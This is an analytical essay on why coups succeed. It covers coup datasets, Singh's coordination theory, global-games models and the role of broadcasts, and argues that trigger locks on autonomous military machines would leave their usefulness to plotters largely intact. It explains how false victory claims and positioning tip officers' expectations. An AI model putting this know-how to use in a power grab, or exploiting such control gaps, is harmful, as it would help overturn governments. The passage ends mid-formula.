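# Why coups are won by positioning and signaling, and what locks on lethal force would miss

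## What a coup is and what a weapon lock does

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders of a state to remove the person who governs it. The plotters who launch one seldom command all of the armed forces. Loyalist units resist them, and uncommitted units hold back until they can tell which side is winning. Much research on coups concerns the uncommitted units. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains the outcome of most coups by what officers expect other officers to do.

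A weapon lock is a technical control that stops a weapon from firing or launching until someone authorizes it. The United States has fitted such locks to nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and engineers could fit a similar device to an armed drone or a robotic vehicle. One argument, based on the research about expectations, is that this would do little to keep such machines from helping a coup, because plotters mostly need forces to stand in the right places and seldom need them to shoot.

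### Coup attempts and how researchers count them

Under a widely used definition from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), a coup attempt is an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. Requiring illegality excludes ordinary political pressure, such as when Thailand's General Anupong bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008. Requiring overtness excludes plots and rumors, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. The plotters may be civilians as long as they belong to the state. Prime Minister Mamadou Dia of Senegal, for example, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Foreign powers may help but not lead, so the fall of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts, although it probably would not have happened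 without the CIA, while the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 does not. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet attempt failed by this rule because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered testing whether the plotters had installed a government of their choosing, but rejected the idea because plotters do not always want to govern. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the leaders barred members of the military from running in the elections that followed. Counting days avoids having to judge what plotters wanted, which nobody can check reliably. The current wording of the rule, on the web page where Powell and Thyne update their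 data, also covers cases in which the plotters' agents hold power.

Powell and Thyne built their dataset by pooling 14 earlier lists, which gave 2,141 candidate events. Merging duplicates left 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of these, two or more sources agreed on the exact date and the outcome. Powell and Thyne confirmed another 73 from press and historical accounts and added seven that no list contained. The total is 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. The discarded events show how loosely earlier writers had used the word "coup". Powell and Thyne found no evidence that 171 of them had happened, 167 involved no overt challenge to the executive, 153 were insurgent fighting and 43 were popular protests.

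The success rate of about one half counts only coups that were openly attempted. It excludes plotters who lost their nerve or whom the police arrested first, so a conspiracy's odds at the start must be lower. The rate has also changed over time. Attempts became rarer after a peak in the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

Other researchers arrive at very different totals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 281 are conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne would leave out. Of the remaining 880, 472 succeeded, or about 54 percent. The two projects therefore differ far more in the number of coups they count than in the success rate they find.

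### Events that resemble coups

In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power. The standard example is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress with the army's support. Powell and Thyne removed 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders from their list of possible coups because nobody in those cases was trying to unseat the executive. But the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used "coup" in 1639 for bold and unlawful acts by princes, and writers began using it for acts against rulers only after the French Revolution, according to Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) in *Forum*.

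A mutiny is a revolt by soldiers or police against their own superiors that does not target the head of government. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who rose against their officers over poor food rations. Unlike coups, revolutions and civil wars involve large sections of the population, who need not have ties to the state. These categories can overlap. Singh, writing for Good Authority in January 2021, argued that most revolutions contain a coup, because they succeed when the military refuses to stop the crowds and sides with them, as happened in Tunisia and Egypt during the Arab Spring. Powell and Thyne also found 38 events in a standard dataset of armed conflicts that they thought were better described as coups.

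In that article, Singh wrote about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He called it an insurrection, arguing that a coup requires some part of the state's military, police or security forces to act, and that the attackers were a civilian mob. Drew Holland Kinney, one of the contributors to *Forum*, disagreed and called it a civilian-led coup attempt. Two other contributors, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, studied internet searches in 19 countries of the Americas and found that interest in the word "coup" also rose around impeachments and mass protests. They suspect that people use the word because it expresses outrage, and doubt that scholars can stop them. The narrower usage is more helpful for questions about military machines because it picks out the cases in which someone turns the state's own forces against its government.

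Even the narrow definition can be hard to apply while events are under way. Late on August 28, 2026, soldiers in Niger, which a military junta had ruled since a coup in 2023, began attacking sites in the capital, Niamey. Loyalists put them down within about a day, with help from Russian troops. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) described a mutiny by men angry at the worsening war against jihadist groups. The defense minister also avoided the word "coup". But the attackers had targeted the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and the airport. *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026), from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, called these the usual three targets of coups in the region and added that the soldiers may have changed their aims during the fighting. Powell and Thyne have tentatively coded the event as a coup attempt.

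### Permissive action links and the two-person rule

A permissive action link is a coded device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, nobody can arm or launch the weapon until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces.

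Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four things such a device might do, in rising order of technical difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission during a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought the devices already in place went some way toward stopping a deranged individual. He thought no one could fully guarantee that a captured weapon would be useless until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when a thief tried to get around the lock. The third goal, controlling troops who already have the weapons, is close to the problem a government faces in a coup.

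Wiesner pointed out that the code could be held at any level of command, down to the American officer who had custody of the weapon in the field. Today only the President can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. After the President does so, the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers still need a code sent from outside. Not every weapon has every type of control. This arrangement is built to stop subordinates from acting without authorization, but in a self-coup the person breaking the law would be the one who gives the authorization.

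The two-person rule is a procedure and needs no special hardware. It requires two authorized people to act together before anyone can take a critical step. For American nuclear weapons, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020*. An offender therefore needs an accomplice. Two people who collude can still defeat the rule, which is one reason the department combines it with background checks, guards and codes.

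These controls suit nuclear weapons because the use that matters is a single act, and the steps that lead to it are few and known in advance. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that governs the system, prohibits pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders. Pre-arming configures the weapon so that one of the later steps will start the sequence toward a detonation. Arming readies it so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. A lock on any necessary step prevents the explosion without interfering with the weapon's storage or time on alert. Governments also use nuclear weapons to deter without firing them, but the threat works only because the weapons could be detonated.

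Even here, the department does not guarantee prevention. Its directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance, and describes use control as a set of measures that prevent "or delay" unauthorized use.

### Positioning, signaling and weapon release

Positioning means putting forces where they can hold places, block movement or detain people. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that soldiers blocked access to the presidential palace and national television during the fighting in Niamey in August 2026, and that the state channel went off the air for just over an hour.

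Signaling covers acts and announcements meant to change what others believe about who will win. Plotters can send a signal before anyone knows whether it is true. In July 2023, at the start of the coup that brought Niger's junta to power, officers declared in a video that they had taken over. A French diplomatic source said this was "not necessarily the case" (Africanews, 2023). Over the next 24 hours or so, according to the Egmont Institute, the plotters gained the support of leading figures across the security forces, and President Mohamed Bazoum lost office.

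Weapon release means firing or launching a weapon at a target. In August 2026, explosive drones struck the rebel soldiers still holding the air base at Niamey's airport, and the Egmont Institute credits the strikes with hastening their surrender.

The same act can fall under more than one of these terms. An armored vehicle parked outside a ministry blocks the door, and every officer who drives past can take it as a sign of who is in charge.

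### The argument about weapon locks

Autonomous forces are military machines, armed or unarmed, that carry out tasks over time without step-by-step human control. Suppose that a state gives its armed machines a lock modeled on the permissive action link. They can then drive, fly, keep watch and stand guard on a commander's orders, but they cannot fire until a code arrives from outside. The argument that plotters could still get most of what they wanted from such machines has four premises:

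1. Plotters win coups by changing what uncommitted units expect.
2. They do this through positions and announcements, usually with little firing.
3. Autonomous forces could do those tasks.
4. A weapon lock constrains only weapon release.

Therefore, a weapon lock leaves most of what autonomous forces could contribute to a coup untouched.

For example, a column of vehicles with locked weapons could leave its barracks at night, block the approaches to the palace and the broadcaster, and stay there. Officers in other garrisons would hear of it and decide that the outcome was settled. Nobody would have ordered a vehicle to fire, so the lock would never be triggered.

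The premises need different kinds of evidence. Records of past coups can help show what wins coups and how much shooting they involve. The premise that machines could take over the work is a forecast about both technology and people, since it assumes that officers would react to a robotic column roughly as they have reacted to a human one. The premise about the lock is nearly true by definition, but it depends on designers confining the control to the trigger. A device that also stopped the vehicles from leaving the barracks would be more than a weapon lock.

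The conclusion is about how much a weapon lock would help. Someone could accept it and still want the lock, because machines that cannot fire without a code cannot shoot at loyalists or a crowd on the plotters' orders alone.

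## Coups as coordination games among military units

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh asked why some coups succeed and others fail once they are under way. Earlier scholars had mostly studied why coups begin and what they lead to. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, meaning that each officer's best choice depends on what they expect the other officers to do.

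### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh argued against two older views. One, which many scholars link to the strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skillful side wins. On this view, the outcome depends on firepower, secrecy and speed, and plotters should seize whatever helps them fight. Singh objected that both sides belong to the same armed forces and hope to govern the same country. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) summarizes the objection in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Neither side wants to ruin the country in a civil war, he writes, so both hold back, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

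The other view treats a coup as an election among officers, in which each backs the side he prefers and the side with more support wins. If this were right, unpopular governments should fall quickly, and plotters should use their broadcasts to explain what the government did wrong. People who study public opinion tend to reason this way. Good Authority's reviewer of Singh's book once judged another coup in Lesotho unlikely because polls showed that most citizens rejected military rule, but later admitted that the polls could not support that forecast.

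In Singh's account, officers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Backing the loser can cost an officer his career or his life, and it can get his soldiers killed fighting their own comrades, so he tries to work out which side the other commanders will join. Unlike the older views, this account implies that a ruler whom nearly every officer dislikes can stay in power as long as each officer expects the rest to obey, and that a weak group of plotters can win if enough officers believe it has already won. Ngo (2025) adds in *Power Lies Trembling* that plotters often occupy parliaments and palaces, which have little military use but show everyone how strong the plotters are.

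Some common features of coups fit all three views. For example, plotters might seize the main radio station to direct their own troops, to win people over, or to convince other officers that the coup has succeeded. The content of their broadcasts is better evidence of which view is right, and Singh found that plotters most often claim to have won.

The views can also be true of different stages of the same coup. Ngo points out that if the Soviet plotters of August 1991 had captured Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, at the start, he could not have later beaten them in the contest over expectations.

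### Evidence from 471 attempts

Singh counted an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and brought in a substantively different one, according to a passage from the book that Anderson (2016) quotes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. By this standard, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded, or 51 percent.

The statistical evidence for the coordination view is that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often and that a country's earlier coups help predict how the next one will end.

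Singh sorted plotters into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top, the majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels who command the fighting units lead them from the middle, and captains, more junior officers and enlisted soldiers lead them from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts in his data, 197 came from the middle or the bottom. Singh argued that low-ranking plotters do worse because they lack the "soft power" to make a coup look settled. A general can call other commanders to a meeting or telephone them, and they will assume he speaks for others.

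In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) used a separate dataset of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 percent. The categories depend more on political position than on rank. Elite officers already belonged to the ruling group, for example as defense ministers, heads of the army or junta members, and all other military plotters count as combat officers. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt was therefore a combat officer coup, although a general took part. His 1954 coup, which pushed that general aside, was an elite officer coup because Nasser by then sat on the junta. At least 49 combat officer coups had a general among the plotters.

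The gap does not prove that expectations decide coups. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, observes that higher rank may simply bring more hard power, since a general can order more troops into the street. Singh's finding that colonels and majors succeed less often than generals, despite having the most direct control over soldiers and weapons, is a partial answer. But a general whose colonels obey him also controls their weapons, so the pattern fits both explanations.

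The evidence from earlier coups is weaker. Singh reasoned that officers who have seen coups succeed will expect the next one to succeed, and that a record of failures has the opposite effect. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that officers think this way. They could blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters, particularly if they respect the new leader. Past coups might also predict later ones because the same weaknesses persist in a country's institutions.

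### What officers in Ghana told Singh

The interviews give more direct evidence of why officers choose a side. Singh spent a year in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, and talked to people who had fought on both sides. He studied seven of the attempts closely. According to Orbach, most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their decision. They had thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both led them to pick the likely winner. Rabinowitz similarly reports that officers did not want to sacrifice subordinates to a lost cause.

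These officers were explaining themselves years later, and "I was protecting my men" is more comfortable to say than "I wanted the president gone" or "I was afraid." We can check their accounts against what happened during the coups. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings took power in one of them with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers, too few to expect to win a battle against an army. According to Ngo, the government helped Rawlings by broadcasting warnings about him and begging people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. Soldiers who heard rumors of a coup, and had no idea how many others had joined, found it safest to stand aside, and each one who did made it easier for the next to do the same.

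Other Ghanaian cases fit less well. In 1967, junior officers tried to overthrow the National Liberation Council, the military government of the time. Singh says they came close because their control of information created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But the attempt collapsed when the plotters met mid-level officers loyal to the government, who arrested them. Rabinowitz thinks the plotters failed because of these officers' loyalty, despite good messaging. She also questions the choice of a 1975 case in which the ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, purged officers and concentrated power in his own hands. Most scholars would call that no more than a self-coup, and we can learn little from it about how uncommitted units choose between two sides.

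Rabinowitz objects more broadly that the ability to send a convincing message may depend on how people see the government. Soldiers will readily believe that a ruler they regard as illegitimate has fallen, but they may dismiss the same announcement about a popular one. Several attempts against Rawlings failed in his early years in office, arguably because he was popular, and Singh did not examine them.

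### Meetings where silence passes for agreement

Singh's account of meetings shows how plotters can win over an officer corps without persuading many of its members. Few people want to be the first to defend a side when the stakes are high. Suppose several generals open a meeting by speaking confidently in favor of a coup, as though the matter were settled. Someone then asks whether anyone objects, and nobody answers. Even if most of the generals oppose the coup, each has now seen that none of the others objected.

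The silence creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before the meeting, a general who opposed the coup could hope that his colleagues felt the same way. Afterward he has reason to think that he is alone, and he knows that the others have drawn the same conclusion about him. To resist, he has to approach people one at a time and risk being reported. Singh calls this "making a fact", which means presenting a coup as already won so that others act as if it were. His emphasis on common knowledge draws heavily on the political scientist Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*.

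The need for a meeting can also protect a ruler. By 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove Acheampong, but they could not meet without him because it would have looked like a plot. Then Acheampong sent one of the generals a letter criticizing the structure of the military command. The general used the letter as a reason to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. His fall fits the election view, since the officers who mattered had turned against him, but that view has a harder time explaining why he stayed in power after losing their support. He stayed because the officers could not safely find out that they agreed.

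### A worked example with ten units

A simple calculation shows how much an officer's expectations can outweigh his preferences. A commander has to back either the plotters or the government. Backing the loser has a payoff of -100, representing prison, execution or a ruined career. Because he values the government's survival, he gains 10 by backing it, whichever side wins.

| The commander's choice | If the plotters win | If the government survives |
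|---|---|---|
| Joins the plotters | 0 | −100 |
| Backs the government | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the plotters winning. Joining them is worth −100 × (1 − *p*) on average, and backing the government is worth 10 − 100 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.5 + 10/(2 × 100) = 0.55. If *p* is higher than that, he joins the plotters even though he prefers the government.

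More generally, the threshold is 0.5 + *v*/(2*L*), where *v* is the value he puts on standing by the government and *L* is the penalty for backing the loser. A commander who favored the plotters by the same amount, so that *v* = −10, would join them at 0.45. Despite their opposite politics, the two men act differently only when both put the plotters' chance between 0.45 and 0.55. Preferences matter more as the penalty shrinks. With *L* = 20, the government's supporter holds out until *p* reaches 0.75. If *v* is as large as *L*, no belief about the plotters' chances will persuade him to join them.

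Now suppose there are ten units. The plotters hold two and need six to win. The other eight commanders, each like the one above, are uncommitted and choose at the same time.

If all eight commanders stay with the government, the plotters have two units and lose. A commander who joined the plotters alone would bring them to three, still too few, and would get −100 instead of 10. If all eight join, the plotters have ten units and win. A commander who held out alone would leave them with nine, still more than enough, and would get −90 instead of 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no commander gains by switching alone. No split among the commanders is stable, because at least one of them would always do better by switching.

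Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the commanders expect. If they all put the plotters' chance of success at 0.2, joining is worth −80 and staying is worth −10, so all eight stay and the coup fails. If news then raises their estimate to 0.7, joining is worth −30 and staying is worth −60, so all eight join and the coup succeeds. The commanders have the same weapons and the same opinions in both cases, and each outcome confirms what they expected.

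Real commanders differ and do not all choose at once. Sociologists describe this kind of situation with a threshold model, in which each person acts after seeing a certain number of others act. Suppose two of the eight would join once they believed the plotters had three units, and the other six would join one at a time, at four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. If the plotters have two units, nobody else joins. But if a false report credits them with a third, the first two commanders join and the plotters really do have four. That brings in the next commander, and so on until the false report has brought all ten units to the same side.

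### What global games add

The example allows two outcomes and does not explain where the change in belief comes from. Economists can narrow the possibilities with global games, a method Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In a global game, each person has a slightly different private impression of the government's strength, rather than exact knowledge of it.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, apply the idea to coups. Let θ be the government's strength, measured as the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down. If θ is zero or less, the government falls even if nobody joins. If θ is above one, it survives even if everyone does. In between, the result depends on how many join. Each officer *i* sees a signal *x*ᵢ equal to θ plus random error, and no officer sees anyone else's signal.

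An officer with an extremely low signal is almost sure that the government is doomed, so he joins regardless of what he expects the others to do. An officer with a slightly higher signal realizes that many colleagues have probably seen signals low enough to make them join, so he joins too. The same reasoning works downward from officers who are sure that the government is safe and so stay out. If the private signals are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and in the only equilibrium, officers with signals below it join and those with signals above it stay out.

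The position of the cutoff depends on the stakes. In a simple case, an officer gains *b* from joining a successful coup, loses *k* from joining a failed one, and gets nothing from staying out. An officer exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying out, so he must put the chance of success at *k*/(*b* + *k*). He doesn't know whether most of his colleagues saw more or less encouraging signals than he did. When the errors in those signals are tiny, he therefore considers every level of turnout from zero to everyone equally likely, and puts the chance that turnout will reach θ at 1 − θ. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the coup succeeds whenever θ is at or below *b*/(*b* + *k*). If the gain and loss are equal, governments fall when half or fewer of the potential participants would be enough to topple them. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold rises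 to three quarters.

The same rule can determine the winner in the ten-unit example. If an uncommitted commander thinks every number of joiners from zero to seven is equally likely among the other seven, joining beats staying by 2.5 points on average, so the plotters narrowly win. If they had started with one unit instead of two, staying would have been better by 10 points and the coup would have failed. A small head start in forces can therefore decide a contest over expectations, which makes the battle and coordination views less opposed than Singh suggests.

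The game has a single equilibrium only if officers' private signals are precise enough relative to what everyone knows. If officers have little information of their own, they all rely on the shared information, and both equilibria return.

It is uncertain how well this describes real coups. Baker and colleagues fitted the basic version of their model to 10,764 country-years between 1950 and 2021, of which 839 had coup attempts and 376 had successful ones. They had no direct measure of how many people joined each attempt, so they counted attempts as large if the Cline Center's registry labels them popular and as small if it labels them conspiracies. Of the 82 large attempts, 71 succeeded, and all 198 small ones failed. The failure of every small attempt is probably weak evidence about turnout, since the registry's conspiracies include plots that never became open attempts. The estimate of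 how noisy officers' information was depends on the same labels. In laboratory experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, players often behaved as if they reasoned only a few steps ahead about one another, and the results gave limited support to the global games solution.

### Protests as signals, and what officers learn from past coups

Everyone who receives a public signal knows that the others have seen it too and can guess how they will respond. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, studied a global game with two groups, one trying to bring a government down and the other trying to keep it in place. Public information influenced both groups equally, even if one had much better private information. A well-connected colonel might know that an announcement is false, but he still has to take it into account if the captains around him are likely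 to believe it.

Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, used this idea to explain why coups often follow protests. Citizens deciding whether to protest face their own coordination problem, and the size of the crowd is evidence of how many are dissatisfied and how vulnerable the leader is. Members of the elite see the crowd and know that their colleagues see it. They "overreact", responding more strongly than the information about the leader would justify, because they also infer from the protest what other members of the elite are thinking. Casper and Tyson reasoned that the effect should be larger where the media are free to report protests, and their data supported this.

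The result for media freedom matters because there are simpler reasons for protests and coups to go together. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, an analysis of domestic protests and coups from 1951 to 2005, proposes that protests also show a government to be illegitimate and make foreign powers less likely to punish those who remove it. Baker and colleagues found more coup activity after years with more protests, but they modeled protest as making a coup more desirable, so their estimate cannot separate that effect from protest's use as a signal. An effect that grows with press freedom is easier to explain if publicity itself is part of the cause, although countries with free media differ from others in many ways.

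Officers also learn from failed coups. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do, in a setting where nobody knows at first how strong a new government is. Suppose the plotters might need either four units or eight. If an attempt with five fails, every officer learns that five is not enough, and knows that the others have learned it too. From then on, officers might not rebel however unhappy they become, because each expects the rest to stay loyal.

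This would help explain why new governments are so prone to coups. In the data of Baker and colleagues, the average time since the last change of regime was 5.7 years where a coup succeeded, 11.5 years where one failed and 16.9 years where none took place. Weak governments also fall early and leave the strong ones behind, which would produce much the same pattern even if officers learned nothing. Little's model has other equilibria in which coups occur later, and in those a worsening economy or a new grievance can make a coup more or less likely. That makes the theory harder to refute, but it may also explain why grievances predict the timing of coups so poorly.

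### Why about half of coups succeed

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) urges caution with any success rate because plotters choose when to act. They wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging, then move at the first opportunity. The success rate therefore measures the odds plotters will accept, and we can't infer from it how strong the governments they attack are.

In the notation used above, plotters will move once their chance of success reaches *k*/(*b* + *k*), which is about one half if they have as much to gain as to lose. If a government makes coups much harder, fewer conspiracies will reach those odds and attempts will become rare, but those that go ahead will still succeed about half the time. The record broadly fits this prediction. Baker and colleagues describe a modest decline in coup activity in recent decades and a comparatively stable success rate. Safeguards could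 therefore deter most plots without much changing the share of coups that fail, which makes that share a poor measure of how well they work.

The argument also casts doubt on Singh's evidence about rank. If plotters choose their moment, the gap between 76 percent for elite officers and 29 percent for combat officers could reflect elites' greater caution rather than better coordination. A defense minister has a comfortable position to lose and may wait for a near certainty, while a captain with few prospects may accept long odds. The success rates would then imply that elite officers act as if failure would hurt them about three times as much as success would help, and combat officers as if success would help more than twice as much as failure would hurt. Those ratios are not absurd, so success rates alone cannot show whether elites coordinate better, and Singh's argument has to rely more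 on his interviews and case studies.

Capozza agrees with Singh that coups are coordination problems within an elite, but disagrees about what each participant contributes. In Capozza's view, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and proximity. Numbers alone add nothing, so a mob does not become a coup by growing. The ten-unit example leaves this out by counting every unit equally. A battalion beside the palace may matter more than five at the border, so an officer who wants to predict the winner will watch that battalion.

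Capozza also explains why undecided officers do not simply wait. The winners purge the losers, so an officer who expects a purge has a reason to act first. A reputation for savagery can therefore help plotters gather support, but only up to a point, because nobody wants to help install a junta that might turn on its own supporters.

### Objections from Germany and Japan

Orbach, who has written books on military rebels in Germany and Japan, generally accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh's conclusions are too strong. Orbach objects partly to the sample, which starts in 1950 and so leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China's warlord period and imperial Japan, and overrepresents Africa and Latin America. The case studies are narrower still, with seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union. Anderson similarly worries that a country where bloodless coups are routine may need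 a different analysis from one like Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's coup broke with a long tradition of legitimate government.

Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts succeeded at similar rates across four regions, with 46 percent succeeding in sub-Saharan Africa, 47 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, 50 percent in the Americas and 56 percent in Asia, so Africa does not stand out. But if Capozza is right about how plotters choose their moment, similar rates could result from very different ways of winning. The data also begin in 1950 and include only 15 attempts in Europe, of which four succeeded.

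Orbach also complains that Singh dismissed ideology. On July 20, 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize power. For some hours nobody was sure whether he had survived, and the plotters' assurances that the whole army was with them influenced many officers. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and late in the afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive. Even supporters of the plot began to desert it. Orbach argues that ideology made Hitler's survival decisive, because both sides believed that ordinary soldiers were too devoted to him to follow their generals against him while he lived. The plotters' continued claims of universal support no longer sounded credible.

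A similar case occurred in Japan on February 26, 1936, when a group of junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated several political and military leaders and occupied part of the city. On the first day the army's leadership was divided, the coup's sympathizers were better placed than its opponents, and some undecided officers were beginning to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the coup and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. The rebels regarded him as divine and had claimed only to be removing his treacherous advisers, so after his order nobody of importance could support them. Their soldiers deserted over the following days.

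The best reply on Singh's behalf is that ideology worked in both cases largely by shaping what officers expected other soldiers to do. Even a German general who did not admire Hitler had reason to abandon the plot if he believed that other commanders' soldiers did. Hirohito's order was an unusually strong public signal because every officer knew that the others would feel bound by it. In terms of the worked example, the shared ideology lowered everyone's estimate of *p*. Singh also allowed that civilians matter when they have strong influence over officers, as the emperor and his courtiers did.

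This reply saves the coordination theory but not the claim that ideology is irrelevant. Predicting what officers will expect of one another requires knowing what they believe about Hitler or the emperor, which a study of Ghana would not reveal. Some officers must also have obeyed Hirohito out of sincere faith. They would have accepted any penalty to stay loyal, so the rebels could not have won them over by claiming victory. Koehler (2026), in *The programmatic coup*, finds that ideology also matters after a takeover, because the political programs that coup leaders announce help explain why coups increase political violence. This finding is compatible with Singh, who was trying to explain who wins.

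Niger's coup of July 2023 took place after the period Singh studied, but in the region that dominates his case studies. The officers claimed victory before they had the support that made the claim true, as Singh's theory would predict. This sequence alone does not show why each commander went along, because one who was glad to see President Bazoum go would have acted the same way as one who merely expected his colleagues to give way.

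## Announcements that make a takeover look settled

When plotters announce on television that they have taken power, commanders in every garrison hear the claim at about the same time, and each knows that the others are hearing it. A commander who hears the same claim by telephone can't tell who else has been called, so he learns little about how his colleagues will react.

In the earlier example of ten units, an uncommitted commander who has heard the plotters' message might expect every colleague who hears it to join them. If he thinks each of the other seven has a 40 percent chance of having heard it, he does better by staying with the government, but at 50 percent he does better by joining the plotters. A broadcast raises every commander's estimate to nearly 100 percent, even if it uses the same words as the call.

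### What plotters try to convey

Plotters need officers to believe that almost everybody in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In Singh's account, they waste their airtime if they use it to explain their grievances. Even a false claim can come true if enough commanders act on it, which Singh calls making a fact.

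Singh told WNYC Studios in July 2016 that plotters first create doubt about whether the government is still in charge, then present themselves as the ones in charge. He warned journalists against reporting that "the military" has taken over. During a coup, one faction of the military is struggling with another, so the phrase implies a unity that the plotters are still trying to bring about.

Officers know that plotters have good reason to lie, so they look for signs of confidence. Singh gives the example of a general who shows his face and says he is taking charge. Because he can't deny his part afterward, people assume he expects to win. Opponents of a coup can signal confidence in the same way. During the 1981 coup attempt in Spain, King Juan Carlos opposed the plotters on television in his military uniform and medals, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating them.

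The plotters' claim becomes more believable if nobody answers it. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the president has lost control. Suppose also that a president still in control has an 80 percent chance of appearing on air within a few hours, and one who has lost control has a 10 percent chance. If those hours pass without an appearance, the officer should raise his estimate that the president has lost control to about 82 percent. He also knows that other officers have noticed the silence.

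Once a coup appears to have succeeded, civilians make the takeover look more settled. Singh wrote for Good Authority in 2014 that opponents of the fallen government celebrate, opportunists join them, and the government's supporters keep quiet to avoid attention. Observers then conclude that the public wanted the coup, although they have not heard from the government's supporters.

Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that, according to Singh, Hugo Chávez's coup attempt against the Venezuelan government of Carlos Andrés Pérez had wide backing but failed because the plotters' message was garbled.

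### Whether control of the media protects rulers

If announcements matter this much, a ruler might protect himself by controlling the media. Dictatorships with strong media control face fewer coup attempts, and those attempts are less likely to succeed. Both patterns come from regression analyses whose variables include a five-level scale of government censorship, from direct and routine to rare.

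Coup attempts may be rarer under media control because plotters can't easily judge their chances when little news circulates. Those who do go ahead may fail more often because they struggle to gain control of public information. Capozza argues that plotters wait for acceptable odds. If they judged those odds correctly, media control would make attempts rarer without making them fail more often, so perhaps plotters in closed countries misjudge their chances. The effect on success comes mainly from coups that aim to change the whole regime, rather than replace one leader with another from the same group.

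This pattern may still fit Singh's reasoning, which at first seems to point the other way. Where the state owns the only station, plotters who capture it are the only people on the air, but a ruler who relies on one station will guard it well. A country with heavy censorship may also have many outlets. Researchers can't yet test this part of his theory directly because they lack worldwide, long-term data on media monopolies. Rulers who censor thoroughly probably also watch their officers closely, which could produce the same pattern even if the media made no difference.

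*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* presents a formal model in which a ruler can gain from a freer press. Informed citizens may protest against him, but they may also protest to bring him back if insiders overthrow him. The ruler weighs the risk of protest against the risk of a coup, and he tolerates more press freedom when citizens already think poorly of him or when they would learn something about him from a coup.

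### When a weak government stays silent

Governments can answer their opponents as well as censor them. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2026), in *Public communication in regime change games*, model a contest between a government and an opposition leader who both know the government's true strength, θ. As in the global game described earlier, citizens see only private signals of θ, but here both sides can distort them. Citizen *i* receives

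*x*ᵢ = θ + *y* − *z* + εᵢ
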